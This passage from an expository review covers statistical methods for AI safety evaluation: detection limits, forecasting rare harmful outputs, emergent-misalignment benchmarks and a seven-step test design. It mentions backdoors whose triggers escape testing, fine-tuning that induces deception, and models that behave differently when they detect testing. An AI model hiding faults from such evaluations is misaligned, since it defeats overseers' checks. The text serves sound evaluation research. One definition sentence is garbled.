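*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful reply for the study of mixtures. The researchers randomly reset the last part of a small Qwen model and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to 0% on MMLU because they did not follow the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the guessing level. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or better. The two clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. Each copy either learned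 the format or did not, and the proportion that learned it rose with the share of exam questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in one score proves little, but some jumps remain even with continuous scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes. The subset matters because averaging over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold that neither group has alone.

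### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that a model fails at a rate p and that a test asks n independent questions. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

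After 300 questions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A test of that size has a 74% chance of missing a failure with a rate of 1 in 1,000, yet that failure would occur about 1,000 times in a million uses. Cutting the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 3,000 questions.

Comparing two models takes even more questions. Kaur calculates that each model must answer about 3,700 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

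These figures assume independent questions, but test writers often produce many variants of one template. The earlier formula for effective votes applies within each template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 questions count as about 88 independent ones, and the limit after a clean result rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

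A test that finds no failures still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a model fails on 1% of questions, a test of 300 questions is unlikely to miss the problem. But this limit applies only to questions like those in the test, so it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test.

The value of a clean result also depends on how well the test separates faulty models from sound ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If the team fails against a given model, the odds that the model is faulty drop by a factor of nine. If the team's success rate against sound models were 85% instead, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate these rates, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost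 never report how often their tests catch them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Asking a model the same question many times gives more information than a single pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each question draws a harmful response. Many questions that seem safe after one try still have a small chance of drawing one, and the few riskiest questions often account for most of the danger.

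Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extend the line. Suppose that Q is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. The left side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, Q will be about 1 in 180 for n = 10,000 and 1 in 50 for n = 100,000. A developer could therefore anticipate failures at a larger scale than the test covered.

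Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 questions, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a remote danger from a likely one, but too rough to set a precise safety limit. Across all the misuse settings, the method underestimated the worst question's risk in 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and always to questions of the same kind. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of every harmful answer.

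Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed the need for a fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal numbers so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected those answers, and corrected for the alteration. If an answer was 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counted as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers per question, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

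Their results also show that a single try can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote its most likely response. After 10,000 tries per request, 74% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer. Some of this rise could come from grading errors, because a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The wording of a request also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was below one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the topic.

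*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a minimum number of answers that a model will give to a prompt before it gives an unsafe one.

Repeating a prompt a few times helps a lot in finding common failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts, and three answers agreed with it on 95%. But a majority verdict is a scoring rule that hides partial failure, since it counts a prompt with two harmful answers in 20 as safe.

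### Different faults behind the same score

A headline score can also miss a change because it averages over different behaviours or asks about the wrong ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares its eight-behaviour benchmark, EMERGE, with the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. The comparison covers 104 fine-tuned versions, from eight models and 13 data sets. For each behaviour, EMERGE expresses the change as a fraction of the room left for it to get worse:

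shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The headline rate tracked the average shift well (correlation 0.84) but was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, versions trained on insecure code had a headline rate of 0.00 but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Versions trained on one set of misaligned mathematics answers also had a rate of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. The formula makes the change in deception look larger than it is, because the original models already scored as deceptive on 46–70% of the test items. From a starting score of 60%, a shift of 0.31 is a rise to about 72%.

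Of the 1,317 pairs of versions with identical headline rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Drawing a different sample of questions typically produced a largest difference of only 0.07. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so they cannot tell how much of the difference would disappear if they retrained them.

The usual score can also overcount misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on fantasy stories. The model then answered serious questions in the style of fiction, and the standard grader marked some of these answers as misaligned. An author of the original study replied that such errors matter less for establishing whether emergent misalignment exists, but are crucial for comparing models.

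### A test in seven steps

The design below combines these remedies with the controls from earlier experiments. It is written for fine-tuning, but a tester could vary the number of disabled parts or faulty agents in the same way.

1. **Train versions with several known contamination shares.** A reasonable start is 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, with more shares added on either side of any bend. Three training runs at each share make 21 runs. A second series should keep the number of bad examples fixed while adding good ones, since the share and the number can have different effects. Even then, the curve may not carry over to other models or data. The share may also be the wrong measure. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which planted faults in a system's components, the amount of traffic through the fault predicted detection better than the fraction of the component that was altered.

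2. **Include a matched benign control.** This is the 0% version. Someone has to write or check its good answers, which should match the bad ones in length and style. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an apparent misalignment effect that differences in response length largely explained. The control cannot reveal harm that any fine-tuning would cause, because it suffers the same harm, so the original model needs testing too.

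3. **Choose questions that the control does not already answer almost perfectly.** Near the ceiling, as in Kaplan's tests with reasoning on, even a large rise in the odds of a bad answer barely changes the score. Finding harder questions takes a pilot study, and the main test needs fresh answers, because questions chosen for bad results tend to give better ones the second time. Hard questions may also be unlike those that users ask, so the results do not give the failure rate in ordinary use.

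4. **Repeat the test without compensation.** For a single model, this means switching off its reasoning, counting single tries and using prompts that resemble the training data. For a team of agents, it means removing the reviewers. The control has to go through the same conditions, because a sound model can also get worse without its reasoning. Each extra condition adds another full set of answers. Nobody can switch off compensation that they do not know about, and self-repair between a model's layers has no off switch.

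5. **Take an internal reading.** In some fine-tuning experiments, internal signals changed before the tested behaviour did. The reading requires access to the model's weights or activations and calibration on versions with a known fault. It also has to come from the right place, as with blood and muscle samples in mitochondrial disease. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, looked for patterns in the weights that fine-tuning adds to a 3-billion-weight model. The method separated healthy from altered versions without an error, though on only 11 test cases. When Paul altered the model by a different technique, the method rated every such version healthier than all those altered by the technique it had been calibrated on. These versions could no longer write coherent text, so a glance at their answers would have exposed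 what the reading missed.

6. **Report every copy as well as the average.** A copy here means one training run or one agent. The average of Zhao and colleagues' 80 models at a 10% share would have described neither cluster. The rule for zero failures applies to training runs as much as to questions. If one run in five goes wrong, three runs will all look fine 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. For large models this is the most expensive step, and few laboratories could afford it. Asking each copy more questions does not help, because it only measures the same few copies more precisely.

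7. **State the detection limit before looking at the results.** If two models both fail at a rate of about r on n independent questions each, Kaplan's limit of 2.8 standard errors works out at roughly 2.8 × √(2r(1 − r)/n). With r at 10% and 1,000 questions, that is 3.8 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many questions. In Kaplan's own tests, the limit was about 3 points with reasoning on and 8 with it off. The calculation itself is free. It covers only random error, so a biased grader or an unrepresentative set of questions can still hide a much larger change.

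### What outsiders can do

People without access to a model's internals can carry out only part of this design. They rarely know what share of the training data was bad, and they cannot train a matched control for a company's private model. Some services do not let users switch off reasoning or the filters that screen answers, so an outside test may measure the model together with the mechanisms that compensate for its faults.

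Outsiders can still ask each question many times, reword it, choose harder questions and compare a new version of the model with an older one. They can also plant a known fault in an open model to check whether their test finds it. This would expose a useless test, but a test that finds the fault may still work less well on a private model, especially if that model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

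Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an earlier model, gives four harmful cases out of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640. An outsider who had that number, and the rate at which the same test detects a model with a known fault, could work out what the result rules out.
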